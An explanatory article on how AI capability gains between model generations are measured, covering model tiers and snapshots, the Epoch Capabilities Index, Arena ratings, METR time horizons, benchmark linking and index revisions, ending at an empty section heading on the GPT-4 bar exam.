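# How smooth AI capability gains are from one model generation to the next, and why the same model tier scores differently on different platforms

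## Model generations, tiers and the meanings of "smooth"

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce new text. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the best known. Developers release new models every few months, and people who have to plan around them want to know how much better the next one will be than the last. They mostly compare scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers. The capability step between two named models is the difference between their scores on the same benchmark.

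Model names make it hard to compare scores across generations and platforms. Some steps from one generation to the next look large and others small, so people disagree about whether progress is steady. A familiar example is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. A score also depends on where and how someone ran the test. Google has sold Gemini in classes with names such as Pro and Ultra, and one such name can cover several models and several ways of running them.

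### What a model's name covers

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, from the summer of 2026, illustrates these terms well because the company explained its naming system. In OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the number stands for the generation, a developer's numbered step in a model family. Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers, meaning size or price classes within the family. At launch, a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $30 from Sol, $15 from Terra and $6 from Luna. OpenAI added that tiers "can advance on their own cadence", and by 17 November 2026 "the new GPT" could mean any of seven models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, in a new tier above Sol, in September, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

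The measured step between generations depends on which tiers are compared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its September 2026 table, GPT-5.5 scores 158.67, while the GPT-5.6 tiers Sol, Terra and Luna score 161.06, 158.86 and 156.21. The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 is therefore a gain of 2.4 points with Sol, a gain of 0.2 with Terra, or a loss of 2.5 with Luna. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive way of running the older generation, scores 161.71, slightly above even Sol. Each of these scores has a 90% uncertainty interval about five or six points wide, so the smaller differences can't support strong conclusions.

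A snapshot, the level below a tier, is one fixed, dated version of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Snapshots let developers keep a model's behaviour constant, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* explains. OpenAI's list of model names for programmers includes both "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" and plain "gpt-5.5", but the plain name doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. In everyday talk, several snapshots can share one name. Google released three snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Epoch scores the March one at 144.63, the May one at 143.04 and the June one at 145.84. The spread among these three, which share a generation and tier, is wider than the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

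People also reach models in different ways. Developers and most evaluators use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Everyone else uses a chatbot product such as ChatGPT, which adds its own components between the user and the model. OpenAI's catalogue, *Models*, lists GPT-5 separately from the "GPT-5 model used in ChatGPT". *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each request. Two people who ask "GPT-5" different questions in the same hour may therefore get answers from different models.

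A tester also has to choose a harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory and tools. For ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI said in a footnote that it used the benchmark's own API harness, did five runs from different random starting points, and carried reasoning over from turn to turn. The last common choice is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists six settings for GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default, and a separate "pro" mode that does more work on each answer. With pro mode on or off, there are nominally twelve ways to run the same weights.

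### Three questions in one

"Are AI gains smooth?" can be about whether capability rises along a regular curve as a developer uses more training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It can also be about whether the frontier, the best score that any model has reached by a given date, rises steadily over time. Or it can be about the size of the step between two releases of one family, which is what a customer notices.

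The size of the step to GPT-5 depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, nearly 24 points above the original GPT-4's 126.19. Epoch AI also compared the models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It put GPT-5's time horizon at 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's at 36 times GPT-3's. Epoch found both of these very large steps consistent with the long-run trend, because years had passed between the releases. Yet on the day GPT-5 came out, it looked like a small advance. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found the model roughly level with rivals on science questions, behind Grok 4 on abstract puzzles, and ahead on hard mathematics only by about as much as the trend implied. OpenAI had released o3 just four months earlier, and GPT-5's ECI score was only about 3 points above o3's 147.06.

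So GPT-5 scored 24 points above the last whole-numbered generation, 3 points above the last strong model, and close to Epoch's frontier trend line, which is at 150.07 on GPT-5's release date. Some of that agreement is expected because GPT-5 is one of the thirteen models used to fit the line. People who argued over whether GPT-5 was a big deal were often comparing it with different baselines.

A model family can also improve without advancing the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available in July 2026, improved on GPT-5.5 but did not beat the record of 162.48 that Claude Fable 5 had set a month earlier.

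Scores can rise smoothly with training compute and still rise unevenly from one model generation to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a score rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer that scales up tenfold each generation gets 5-point steps, while one that waits and scales up a hundredfold gets a 10-point step from the same curve. Steady progress at the frontier over time also doesn't show that compute grew steadily, because better training methods may have made up for slower growth in compute.

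Public data offer little help in separating the effects of compute, algorithms, data, thinking time and test procedure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, the organisation that devised that measure. The gaps are systematic. Developers had not disclosed compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon. A smooth line can be drawn through the seven points, but, as Costa notes, it doesn't show which of these factors produced the gains. Costa selected the 62 systems rather than surveying all of them, but a wider sample would have to include many figures that are now undisclosed to change this conclusion.

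Even for the frontier alone, "smooth" can mean that scores rise without jumps or that they rise at a constant rate. Progress can be smooth in the first sense but not the second. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of the ECI frontier to April 2024. Such a change in slope doesn't require any single model to score far above its predecessors.

### The staircase

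Release dates alone can make steady progress look jerky. Suppose capability inside a laboratory rises evenly by 14 index points a year, which is about the rate Epoch measured for the ECI frontier from September 2024 to the summer of 2026. Suppose also that the laboratory puts out its best model every four months. Users then see no change for four months, followed by a step of

$$14 \times \tfrac{4}{12} \approx 4.7 \text{ points},$$

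then another flat stretch, then another 4.7 points. A chart of the released models is a staircase, and underneath it is an even ramp with no discontinuity anywhere.

The expected step equals the rate times the gap between releases. With a release every two months the steps shrink to 2.3 points, and with one a year they grow to 14. If the laboratory delays one model by two months and then returns to its timetable, users get a 7-point step followed by a 2.3-point one. The delay alone makes this look like a breakthrough and then a stall.

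The same arithmetic gives a fair test for a real jump. Subtracting the gain expected over the gap at the old rate from the observed step, then dividing the remainder by that rate, gives the extra progress in years. At 14 points a year, a 10-point step after four months leaves 5.3 points unexplained, which is 0.38 years, or about four and a half months, of extra progress. Whether that counts as a "discontinuity" is a matter of taste, but it gives people a number to debate instead of an impression that a model "felt like" a leap.

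Developers release models on different dates, so the frontier advances more smoothly than any single developer's models do. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models (models that work through a problem before they answer) set a new ECI record on release, with an average gain of a little over 2 points from one record to the next.

The ramp is an assumption that outsiders can rarely check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimate that its agents' success rate on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Those two figures are equally consistent with a steady climb and with one big jump between those months. The staircase therefore shows that visible steps don't prove a discontinuity, but it doesn't rule one out.

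One step of ordinary size isn't much help either, since 4.7 points is less than the width of the uncertainty interval on a typical recent model. Two models' errors may partly cancel when both were tested on the same benchmarks, and Epoch has since rebuilt the index around a Bayesian statistical model, partly so that readers can compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). It is safer to compare scores only within the same version of the index. The rate of 14 also describes a particular period. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

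### What goes into a score

So far a score has counted as a fact about a model. Costa's audit starts from the objection that it is a fact about a model, a test and a procedure on a certain day, and puts this in one equation, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

$$\text{score} = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \text{error}$$

The score is the reported number, and the error includes luck. θ (theta) is the model's underlying capability, which nobody observes directly, and h is how a particular test turns that capability into a score. The other letters represent the circumstances.

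| Letter | Meaning | With GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| m | the model | Sol, Terra or Luna; a request for plain "gpt-5.6" goes to Sol |
| b | the benchmark | ExploitBench or GeneBench |
| v | the benchmark's version | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| p | the prompting or harness | ExploitBench's own API harness |
| r | the inference budget, or resources spent on answering | reasoning effort from "none" to "max" |
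| j | the judge | a program, a person or another model that marks the answers |
| t | the date | the June preview or the July release |

Costa calls this an accounting identity. He does not estimate θ from it, and the equation makes no prediction. Its use is as a checklist. Suppose a tester runs an old model under conditions p, r and j, and a new one on the same version of the same benchmark under conditions p′, r′ and j′. Leaving error aside, the difference between the two scores is

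$$\big[h(\theta_{\text{new}}; p, r, j) - h(\theta_{\text{old}}; p, r, j)\big] + \big[h(\theta_{\text{new}}; p', r', j') - h(\theta_{\text{new}}; p, r, j)\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the change in capability as measured by this test, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of running the new model differently, which is zero only if the conditions match. A headline figure such as "up 10 points on last year's model" is the sum of the two.

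Test conditions can differ in ways that are easy to miss. By default, GPT-5.6 can reuse its reasoning from all earlier turns of a conversation, whereas OpenAI's older models reuse only that of the current turn. A tester who reuses last year's script and changes only the model's name therefore changes p as well as m. Changing the judge can also affect scores. Costa cites work in which a fixed set of answers got different scores after the researchers replaced the language model that marked them. A new version of a benchmark changes h itself, and Costa found that even two versions of METR's time-horizon test did not differ by a constant shift.

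The platform, the service through which the tester reaches the model, has no letter of its own. The other letters cover its effects. A chatbot with a router can change m from one question to the next, and a product's built-in instructions and tools belong to p. OpenAI's safety filters can block or pause GPT-5.6's answers on biology and cybersecurity, and a blocked answer will normally count as a failure however capable the model is. Speed can also matter. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, on an internal API faster than the public one. When it converted the timings to public speeds, some runs exceeded the test's limits of two and six hours, so the same weights might have run out of time on the public service.

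The equation also allows θ to have several components, in which case the step between two models may not be a single number. thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence of a frontier model but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it is what we would expect if the model had improved on some components of θ and declined on others.

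Errors can also repeat from one score to the next. Of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, which uses shared tasks and a shared fitting method. If those tasks overstate the ability of a certain kind of model, they do so every time, and a line through the 52 points looks better supported than it is.

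## Putting different models on one capability scale

Subtracting an old model's score from a new one's measures progress only if both took the same test and the test was neither too easy nor too hard to show a difference between them. Models released years apart rarely meet that condition. Old tests saturate, meaning every strong model scores close to the maximum, and earlier models would have scored near zero on tests hard enough for today's models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

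Random guessing also scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Between those limits, equal gains in score may not be equally impressive. A model that goes from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has removed half.

Researchers therefore try to estimate some quantity behind the scores. Epoch's index does this from many benchmarks at once, the Arena leaderboard from people's votes, and METR from the length of the tasks that models complete. All three rely on the logistic function,

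$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. It gives 50% at x = 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3, and then flattens out. Below zero it mirrors this, with 27% at −1, 12% at −2 and 5% at −3.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the score of model m on benchmark b as

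$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. It is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a slightly better model then solves many more of them, and shallow when they range from trivial to nearly impossible.

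Here is a made-up example with two tests and three models. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 95% | 12% | 3 |
| New | not taken | 50% | 5 |

Old scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which is 0. Middle scores 95% on the same test, which puts its capability 3 units higher, at 3. Middle scores only 12% on the hard test, which puts it 2 units below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 5. New scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 5. Old and New are therefore 5 units apart, and we can compare them without a shared test because Middle took both.

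The equation also predicts the missing scores. Old would score 0.7% on the hard test, and New would score 99.3% on the easy one. On the easy test alone, the gain would be 45 percentage points from Old to Middle and 4 points from Middle to New, which could suggest that progress had almost stopped. On the hard test alone, the gains would be 11 and then 38 points, which looks like a sharp acceleration. On the common scale, the two steps are 3 units and 2 units.

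The example is easier than real life because its slopes are assumed. If the hard test's slope were 2, Middle's score of 12% would put it only 1 unit below the test's difficulty, and the step from Middle to New would shrink from 2 units to 1. One shared model isn't enough to determine which slope is right. A second could be enough in principle, but a model with a capability of 2 would score about 5% on the hard test if the slope were 1 and about 2% if it were 2, a difference of three answers on a hundred questions.

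Epoch has far more data than this. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have if every model had taken every benchmark. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks to one another. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

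Some of the scores come from Epoch's own runs, which use a consistent set-up. Others come from outside sources, which generally didn't use the same harness for every model on a given benchmark. The equation has no term for the harness, so a model that outside sources tested with a better harness will look more capable than it is.

#### Anchors and intervals

Scores alone don't determine the numbers on this scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has 2.65.

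The public ECI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart in the paper and 23.8 points apart in Epoch's September 2026 table, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 23 ECI points. Only the differences between scores are meaningful because the zero is arbitrary, so the ratio of 150 to 130 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

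Those distances are still hard to picture. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a unit, since many people have used both models. By that measure, o1-mini, with a capability of 2.16, was about half a unit better than GPT-4. They concede that people's impressions of models are vague, and that nobody knows offhand what a model two units beyond today's could do. Epoch AI instead makes the number concrete by using the equation to chart the score that a model with a given ECI should get on each benchmark.

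The error bars in the paper show how far one model's estimated capability can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse. They measure sensitivity and have no probability attached, unlike the uncertainty intervals that Epoch publishes with the ECI. Neither accounts for the possibility that the logistic curve is the wrong shape, or that one number can't describe a model. Estimates also get worse at the edges of the data. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them and most results sat on the flat part of the curve.

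The scale assumes that one number can fully describe a model's capability. This is false, as its authors say, but for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number still accounts for 81% of the variation in results on average. The prediction errors differ by model family. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The measured gap between a Gemini model and a Claude model can therefore change when Epoch adds more coding or image tests.

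### Arena ratings

The Arena leaderboard uses no answer key at all. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns those votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A has a rating of R<sub>A</sub> and model B has R<sub>B</sub>, the expected probability that A wins is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

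Two models with equal ratings have even odds of winning a head-to-head vote. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. *Chatbot Arena*, a post by LMSYS, the group that launched the site, includes an early table that rates GPT-4 Turbo at 1217 and the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 at 1153. That 64-point gap means voters should prefer the newer model 59% of the time.

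This formula has the same form as the ECI equation. It equals σ((R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub>)/174), with the opponent in place of the benchmark and the same slope for every opponent. As with ECI, adding a constant to every rating leaves the result unchanged. The 400 is a convention from chess.

The Arena first used Elo, the rating system of chess federations, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits human players because their skill changes, but a fixed snapshot of a model doesn't change. LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same win-probability formula but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, regardless of their order. This made the ratings more stable. LMSYS calculates confidence intervals by resampling the votes many times and recalculating the ratings each time, so a new model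 with few votes gets a wide interval.

The switch also led LMSYS to separate the votes for two snapshots of GPT-4, which it had been pooling, because Bradley–Terry assumes that a model's strength stays constant. When a developer offers a model only under an undated name, votes from before and after an unannounced change still count toward one rating.

An Arena rating has a clearer meaning than an ECI score because it predicts votes, which anyone can count. But those votes depend on who visits the site and what they ask. If visitors start asking harder questions, the gaps between ratings can change even though the models haven't.

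### Time horizons

METR compares models with people. It records how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of success against task length, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay about these scales, writes as

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(\log h-\log t)\big).$$

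Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the model should succeed half the time. The slope α describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

A hypothetical model has a 50% time horizon of four hours, and each doubling of task length lowers x in the logistic function by 0.7. It would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Anyone who quotes a time horizon without the success rate could be off by a factor of four for this model, and by more for one with a flatter curve.

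The time horizon can saturate much like any other test, because the fit needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks and little remained to show where its limit was. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* recounts that the figure had reached 17 hours by the spring of 2026, and that METR said its methods could no longer measure the horizon accurately.

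Time horizons and the ECI mostly agree, which is some evidence that both pick up something real. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both numbers, fitted a line to about 60% of them and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, accounted for 75% on its own, and the median single benchmark for 62%. Their line, with the horizon in minutes, is

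$$h=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}.$$

It gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were unrelated, because METR's tasks involve a lot of coding and Epoch's benchmarks also include some. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of capability, or a little over 4 ECI points.

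A steady rise on the ECI corresponds to a horizon that doubles repeatedly, so the same progress looks like a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before comparing the two measures, to put progress on a roughly linear scale.

### Do these scales have units?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither of the two charts is right, because nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of extra capability. Temperature has such a scale in degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, whichever thermometer one uses. Claims that AI progress is smooth, or that one step was twice as large as another, seem to require a similar scale for capability.

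The argument has two parts, which depend on different evidence. The first is whether equal steps in score reflect equal steps in the ability being tested. The second is whether that ability is what people care about. If I beat you on a mathematics test, I'm probably better at mathematics, even if the test is fairly rough. But scoring 6 out of 10 against your 4 doesn't make me 50% better. To support a claim about how much better one model is than another, the score has to track the tested ability very closely, and that ability has to match what people care about very closely.

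On the ECI, the evenness comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose. Ho and colleagues also tried a curve (statisticians call it a link function) that rises in a straight line and stops at 0% and 100%. According to the essay, it fitted the data about as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the logistic. We can't tell from the data which curve to use, although the choice affects how far apart two models are on the scale. The essay calls this a fairly minor problem because the broad picture hardly changes. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with models' simple ranks, so most of the shape would stay the same under any reasonable choice of curve.

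Its more serious concern is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the scale changes along with the models. If capability gains slowed while new benchmarks became better at telling similar models apart, small real differences would produce large differences in score, and progress could appear steady. The slopes in the equation can correct for this, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data would determine only the order of the models.

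The essay finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. It suggests that part of the acceleration Epoch dates to 2024 could come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. It also calls the analysis far from conclusive, which seems right, because the same pattern would appear if the tests had become sharper and the equation had corrected for that properly.

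Treating time horizons in minutes as amounts of capability gives an odd result, even though minutes have a true zero and equal steps. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, the gain of 426 between these two releases is larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Few people who used both Opus models would choose the description in minutes. The minutes also depend on who did the tasks when METR timed them. On some tasks taken from METR's own code, its staff were about ten times faster than the people it had hired to provide the task times.

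Arena ratings come closest to a scale on which equal gaps mean the same thing, because a 100-point lead should mean the same odds against any opponent. But they don't measure how much more useful one model is than another, since winning ten votes for every one lost doesn't make a model ten times as useful.

I can't rebut the claim that capability in general lacks a unit. But many useful claims don't need one, and it helps to check whether they still hold when the capability scale is stretched or compressed.

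Stretching the capability axis does not change the order of models, so if GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on one version of the axis, it is ahead on all of them. Time lags don't change either. If a new model matches the best model of ten months ago, it does so on every version of the axis, because the claim only compares positions. Rates of gain hold only within one scale. "The frontier gained 14 ECI points a year" is a fact about ECI points that someone can check next year, regardless of how much capability a point represents.

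Claims about jumps depend more on the choice of scale. Suppose the best time horizon rises from 2 hours to 4 in six months, then to 8 in the next six. Measured in doublings, the second increase is exactly on trend. Measured in hours, continuing at the earlier rate would have given 6, so the extra 2 hours count as six months of unexpected progress at that rate. A jump that appears on several scales is therefore more credible than one that appears on only one.

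### Linking an old test to a new one

Even a rate within one scale needs the scale to stay the same, and tests change. Linking means placing scores from two versions of a test on one scale by means of models that took both. Costa tried this with a simple equation,

$$g(\text{new score})=a+\beta\,g(\text{old score})+\text{error},$$

where g is the scale on which one compares the scores, such as a logarithm. If β (beta) is 1, the new version moves every model by the same amount and the steps between models survive. If β is above 1, the new version stretches those steps.

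Seven models had time horizons on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's test. Costa compared the new horizons with the old ones on a logarithmic scale and found a slope (β) of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models that differ by a factor of 2 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. This is a large effect for a forecaster, because a horizon that doubled every 7 months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, without any change in the models. The ends of the interval give 6.9 and 5.0 months, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. When Costa left out one model at a time, β stayed between 1.126 and 1.275, so at least no single model produced the result.

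His other comparison shows how much the result depends on g. It uses six models with scores on both MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options and more emphasis on reasoning. β was 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms, which suggests that MMLU-Pro stretches the differences between models a great deal. But β was 0.976 with log-odds, which undo the logistic curve, and 1.043 with a similar conversion based on the bell curve, which suggests almost no stretching. Log-odds suit percentages better because they allow for the crowding of scores near 100%, though Costa notes that this doesn't make them uniquely correct. He also treats the comparison as a stress test, since MMLU-Pro differs too much from MMLU to count as a new edition of it.

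The result of 0.976 is weak evidence that the scale stayed the same. With six or seven models, a comparison like this has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is at least about 25%. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change would require 31 shared models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, assuming similar noise and spread of scores. Choosing models from across the whole range of ability could reduce those numbers.

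Costa's paper is a single-author preprint with tiny samples. His method also treats the old scores as exact, but they contain errors, and such errors usually pull β towards zero. The value of 1.206 could therefore be too low as easily as too high. His argument for larger overlaps doesn't depend on the exact figure, and the width of his intervals supports it, if anything.

The ECI is a much larger linking exercise. It gives each benchmark its own slope, so β doesn't have to be 1, and it can use results from dozens of other benchmarks to help place a new one on the scale. It still needs enough models with middling scores on both old and new tests. If all the older models score zero on a benchmark, their scores provide almost no information about how far behind they are.

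### When the index itself changes

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of language models, is simpler. It is a weighted average of scores on a set of evaluations, which the company replaces as models master them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions in 2026, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.1 in November. When version 4.0 swapped three nearly saturated tests for harder ones, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI.

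Smaller revisions can also change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade answers on three of its tests. In September, it raised a time limit on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had been counted as failures. Both changes were probably improvements, but models tested before and after them would have faced different conditions under the same test name.

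Version 5, from October 2026, was a bigger change. It added FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond and a hard subset of CritPt v2, which together make up half of the index. The other half comes from tests already in version 4.3, some of them revised. Scores shifted a lot for models that had not changed. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.3 above GLM-5.3 Flash, which had 42 points. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 32 on version 5, a drop of at least 10 points.

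The gaps between models also changed, which is a worse problem for anyone measuring steps in capability. ITHome puts the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, at 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. The 12-point figure generously counts Kimi as open-weight, because its developer had announced but not yet released its weights. The gap between the leader and the best models that people could already download was 26 points.

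ITHome's explanation is that the new index removed gains that developers had made by optimising for public tests. Private questions or hidden answers account for 60% of version 5, up from 45% of version 4.3. This may well be part of the explanation, but Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects, difficulty and weights, and open-weight models may be weaker at the work that now counts for more. Comparing scores on the tests that both versions share would distinguish between these explanations better than comparing the two totals, which can't separate them.

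Models with equal totals can have different strengths. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but Astra was better at Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, while Fable was better at AA-Briefcase and SciCode. Dropping a benchmark, as version 5 did with SciCode, can break a tie even though we have learned nothing new about either model.

Some users have stopped using the index for historical comparisons. Globaia used it to chart the race between developers until November 2026, then switched to the ECI because version 5 of the index re-scored only the newest models and could no longer show the race from 2023. Epoch also revises the ECI, refitting all of it as it adds models and benchmarks, and earlier scores can shift by a few points. But each refit puts old and new models on the same revised scale, so one edition still contains all the scores needed for a comparison.

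Artificial Analysis has since released a similar scale, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The Progress Index covers major models since November 2022 and, according to ITHome, draws on Epoch's method. Artificial Analysis describes it as a single scale that stays consistent over time, estimated with item response theory, the branch of test statistics behind the ECI equation. The Intelligence Index remains its measure of the current frontier. The Progress Index is the better of the two for measuring the gain from one generation to the next, though like the ECI it depends on overlapping tests and on the shape of the curve. Its chart shows each model at its highest-scoring reasoning effort, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* notes, so a customer who uses a cheaper setting may see a different gain.

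## How large the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is between 4 and 13 points on the ECI, depending on which snapshots one compares. OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for a series of models from March 2022 to January 2024, some of which came out after GPT-4. The ECI didn't exist when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so the step became famous through the company's own test results.

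### OpenAI's comparison in March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, the scores were 48.1% and 67.0%. The gain in percentage points was slightly larger on HumanEval, but GPT-4 made 55% fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on MMLU and 36% fewer on HumanEval.

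The widest gap was on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, where the score rose from 57.1% to 92.0%. OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice questions in GPT-4's training data. It also prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step, while its table lists no such prompting for GPT-3.5. Some of the 35-point gain therefore came from the practice questions and the prompt, but the published figures don't show how much.

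OpenAI also tested two versions of the model under the name GPT-4. It ran the benchmarks on the base model, which was trained only to predict text, and the exams on a version trained further on people's ratings of answers. The two versions did equally well on average on the exams' multiple-choice questions, so the choice of version probably had little effect on those scores.

GPT-4's exam gains over GPT-3.5 were more uneven than is commonly thought. GPT-4 did no better on 8 of the 34 exams in OpenAI's table. GPT-3.5 already had the top mark on three of those. The two models also got identical marks on the writing part of the GRE (a test for graduate school) and on two school exams in English, and GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on a mathematics contest where GPT-3.5 scored 36. By contrast, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy programming puzzles from the website Leetcode, while GPT-3.5 solved only 12.

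OpenAI's last comparison was closer to ordinary use because it used 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and the API. Human raters saw one answer from each model, without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. In the Arena formula, that corresponds to a lead of about 149 rating points. The lead on everyday traffic was probably smaller, because OpenAI had removed short and very common prompts, such as greetings, on which the two models probably would have given similar answers.

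### The bar exam

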